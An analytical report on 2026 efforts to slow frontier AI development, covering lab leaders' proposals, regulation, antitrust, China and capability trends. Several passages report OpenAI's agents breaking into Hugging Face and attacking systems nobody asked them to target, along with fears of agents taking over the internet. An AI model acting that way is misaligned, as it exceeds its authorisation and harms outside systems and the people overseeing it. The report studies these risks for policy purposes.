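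Security fears explain these restrictions best. Officials used a national security power after a lab had demonstrated a dangerous ability. They also kept the details secret, which a government trying to please worried voters would be unlikely to do. Company lobbying is an unlikely cause because the restrictions hurt two of the largest labs. Republican hostility toward Anthropic may have contributed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman." But hostility toward Anthropic can't explain why officials restricted OpenAI too.

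The restrictions delayed the use of existing models more than the development of new ones. Anthropic's models were off the market for 19 days, nearly all in the second quarter. Its revenue that quarter was still about 144% higher than in the previous one, so the withdrawal can't have done its business much damage. A ban lasting many months would be different, because a lab without income can't keep buying compute.

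### The employees' letter

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier." It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by August 2, according to the software developer Willison (2026). The signatories worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller companies.

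They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress," and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They didn't ask any company to slow down. They turned to the government because a lab that slows down alone may lose ground to less cautious rivals. Their main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors, perhaps faster each time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of the signatories. He told Nolan that they were worried about how the technology was advancing and wanted to be able to slow it later, but didn't want a pause.

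The letter is weak evidence that employees put pressure on their employers, because many of the employers agreed with it. Amodei, several other Anthropic founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. OpenAI said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future," in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The timing suggests that the break-in and progress in automated research prompted the letter, rather than public opinion.

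Disagreements between staff and managers are a better test of employees' power. In September, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Two months later, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released. Some wanted to stop training new ones entirely, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

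Less than a week after that report, Anthropic announced its training delay. Employees may have contributed to the decision, because researchers who stop trusting a lab may leave it. Amodei says he deliberately uses the competition for researchers. When candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. But he also says he shares the safety concerns, so the delay doesn't show that his staff changed his mind.

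### What company leaders proposed in September

On September 12, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for labs to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a large group of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable group could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

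Amodei's plan had three steps. Labs would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He argued that an extra year or two would now be very useful. Anthropic adopted the first step immediately, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026).

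Within nine hours, the leaders of three rival labs had backed him. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI division, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman agreed that labs needed to control the pace of frontier development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) suggests that the companies may have wanted to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and legislators had realized they could win votes by being tough on AI.

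*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The one-page accord calls for outside evaluators, oversight by company boards and other controls. Trump called it "morally binding," but it has no legal penalties. Recent safety failures gave both the White House and the companies a reason to act, and the companies got a form of self-regulation they could accept. The same day, OpenAI presented a large set of new products, including a personal assistant.

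### The November proposals and Anthropic's delay

Amodei went further on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside labs. The law would also let the government block the training or release of models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities. A lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

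The faster AI is improving itself, the more this wait would slow development. Suppose a lab needs 180 days to build each generation of models and can't start until it is allowed to use the previous one. A wait of 60 to 90 days would cut the number of generations it builds each year by a quarter to a third. If automated research shortened the work to 30 days, the same wait would cut the number by two-thirds to three-quarters. The actual reductions would be smaller, because the lab could keep working with its older models while it waited.

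Anthropic also took some steps on its own. It delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving models to safety work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that the company will now wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require.

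Amodei said no particular incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Outsiders can't check whether pre-training would otherwise have started in November, and training schedules also slip for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of compute. Moving 100 people is more convincing evidence of a change in priorities, since a lab wouldn't need to do that to disguise a late project.

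### Limits on how capable AI can become

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal on November 30. They want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They warned that even AI with the right goals might be too far beyond human understanding for people to control.

The proposal requires a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability p<sub>i</sub> to the word that actually comes next at each of N places in a text, then:

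perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p<sub>i</sub>)

A model that always assigns the right word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. If that chance improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and labs can use it to compare models on the same text, though they need to adjust for vocabularies that divide words differently.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. He added that labs could manipulate it, for example by making a model slightly worse at predicting the test text while keeping its other abilities. A limit on perplexity would also push labs toward reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and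 developers reward its successes. That can make a model much better at programming without making it better at predicting text.

Kaplan works for a competitor, but OpenAI's own shift toward the later stages of training with GPT-5 supports his argument. Perplexity also doesn't directly compare models with people. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even small language models predicted the next word better than humans. Practical tests would measure a model's abilities better, though labs can train for those as well.

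### Do the proposals serve the companies that made them?

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. He argues that large labs can easily afford audits and evaluators, especially if they sell a single family of models, but companies with many small custom models can't. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the same suspicion.

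A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October gives this criticism some support. The bill covers models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and Sacks warned that it would eventually include far smaller startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Leading labs passed that limit years ago. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which it released in July 2024. A startup could therefore reach the limit while still far behind the frontier. Congress could solve this by raising the limit each year.

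Anthropic has other commercial interests in this debate. Willison notes that it did not sign a recent industry letter defending open-weight models, which compete with the models it sells. Anthropic says it has never wanted to ban open-weight models, but it wants action against companies that copy a model's abilities by training on its answers at industrial scale.

However, safety advocates criticized Anthropic's draft because it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by proving in court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a license. By November 30, Amodei was asking for evaluators that the government runs or licenses. A company that wanted only to burden its competitors would probably have asked for the stricter rules from the start. The draft would also have overridden some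 state laws, which could benefit Anthropic, though the company promised to rewrite that part.

In September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their calls for a slowdown were a bid for regulatory capture or an "election-season psyop." Anthropic has since met the challenge in a small way. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial." The calls for a slowdown also continued after the election, which weakens the idea that they were an election tactic. But the Democrats' victory made regulation more likely, so the companies still had a reason to try to influence it.

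On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. American law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they offer, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behavior alone isn't enough to support such a case. Praising a rival's essay doesn't commit a company to anything, and the companies continued to release models.

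The lawsuit could still make them reluctant to discuss a joint slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to explain what companies may discuss.

### The argument that China would gain

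Trump called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy" in September, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). His more serious argument is that China would gain if American labs slowed down. Amodei partly agrees, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, and that slowing more would create a serious risk to national security.

This limit is a problem for Amodei's plan, which he hopes will gain an extra year or two for safety research, because the American lead has averaged only about seven months. If American labs worked at half their normal speed and Chinese labs continued at theirs, the lead would disappear in 14 months, and the slowdown would have gained only seven months. The lead would last longer if Chinese progress depends on copying American models. Otherwise, Amodei can get the extra year or two only with China's cooperation.

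Some critics who want a longer slowdown agree that China is the obstacle. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China refused, he would have American labs resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful development will turn out well.

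The US government hasn't ruled out cooperating with China on AI. When Trump hosted a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help in an emergency, but it wouldn't limit which AI models either country may train.

### The midterm elections

By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Democratic Senator Mark Warner told the Associated Press that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment." Most Republican leaders deferred to Trump or urged caution, though Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into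 OpenAI.

Both sides of the debate spent heavily on the elections. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an American group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Leading the Future, a campaign group that prefers one national standard to strict state laws, announced that it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, who later proposed limits on superintelligence. Brockman may have changed his mind, or he may prefer limits that labs agree on among themselves.

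Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on November 3, but it isn't clear that AI helped them, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterms anyway. Sanders said AI had become a major campaign issue all over the country, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. But Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and the ballot measures on data centers.

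Transformer also found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and the pro-safety ones did well. This doesn't show that the money mattered, because groups choose whom to support. A group that backed mostly Democrats would have had a good year even if it had spent nothing.

The elections could not have produced a federal law by December, because the new Congress doesn't meet until January. Its bills will also need Trump's signature or two-thirds of the votes in each house. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) argues that this obstacle will favor lighter rules. The public supports regulation more strongly than it supports the companies asking for it. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek, 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, but 74% didn't trust the leaders of AI companies. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports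 that many in Washington regard those leaders as a political liability. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

### Has capability growth slowed?

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, shows no slowdown. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, scored 174, beating the previous record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the usual rate of about 14 points a year, a five-point gain is about four months of progress. Epoch AI said the new score was above the earlier trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score within days.

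The companies whose leaders supported a slower pace in September also continued to compete:

| Company | Its leader's position on September 12 | What happened by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei called for slower improvement | It released Fable 5.2 and delayed its next training run |
| OpenAI | Altman agreed | It released GPT-6.2 Astra and put off selling shares to the public |
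| Google DeepMind | Hassabis called the direction correct | It released its fourth model in seven weeks on November 18 |
| SpaceXAI | Musk said Amodei was right | Musk predicted that its next major model would pass Anthropic's Opus 5.5 within two or three months |

The four largest spenders all raised their spending plans during the year, and Anthropic's disclosed computing commitments grew sharply between September and November. This isn't necessarily hypocritical, since a lab can use compute to serve customers or study safety. But the companies evidently don't expect a slowdown to reduce their need for compute much.

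These measures couldn't yet have detected a slowdown that began in September. If Amodei's call had immediately halved the index's growth, from 14 points a year to seven, the best score twelve weeks later would have been only about 1.6 points lower. A single release had just raised the record by five points, and the shortfall wouldn't reach that size until about June 2027.

Labs had also started training the models they released this fall well before the November proposals. Anthropic's delay affects a model that will need months of training and testing after January. Six weeks of normal progress adds only about 1.6 points to the index. The delay might not affect the record at all, because the record depends on the best model from any company, and a rival could set it while Anthropic waits.

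Another weakness of the index is that it covers only models outsiders can test. Anthropic has pushed back its release schedule for frontier models. If labs train as quickly as before but release their models later, the index will show a slowdown that hasn't happened inside the labs. The index could also miss a real slowdown. If automated research would have doubled the growth rate to 28 points a year, and pressure held it to 20, AI would have slowed considerably, but the index would still be rising faster than its old trend.

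### Use kept growing

Although 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, AI use is growing. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees told Gallup that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, up from 45% a year earlier. Daily use rose from 10% to 16%. About a quarter of American businesses now use AI, according to Census Bureau figures.

People who worry about AI have little reason to stop using it, because one person's refusal won't change how quickly labs develop it. Refusing could also put them at a disadvantage at work, and some employers expect their staff to use AI. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to about 47% in the third quarter, from 144% in the second, but its revenue was 12 times as high as a year earlier. Computing capacity was scarce, so the slower growth doesn't show that customers were turning away.
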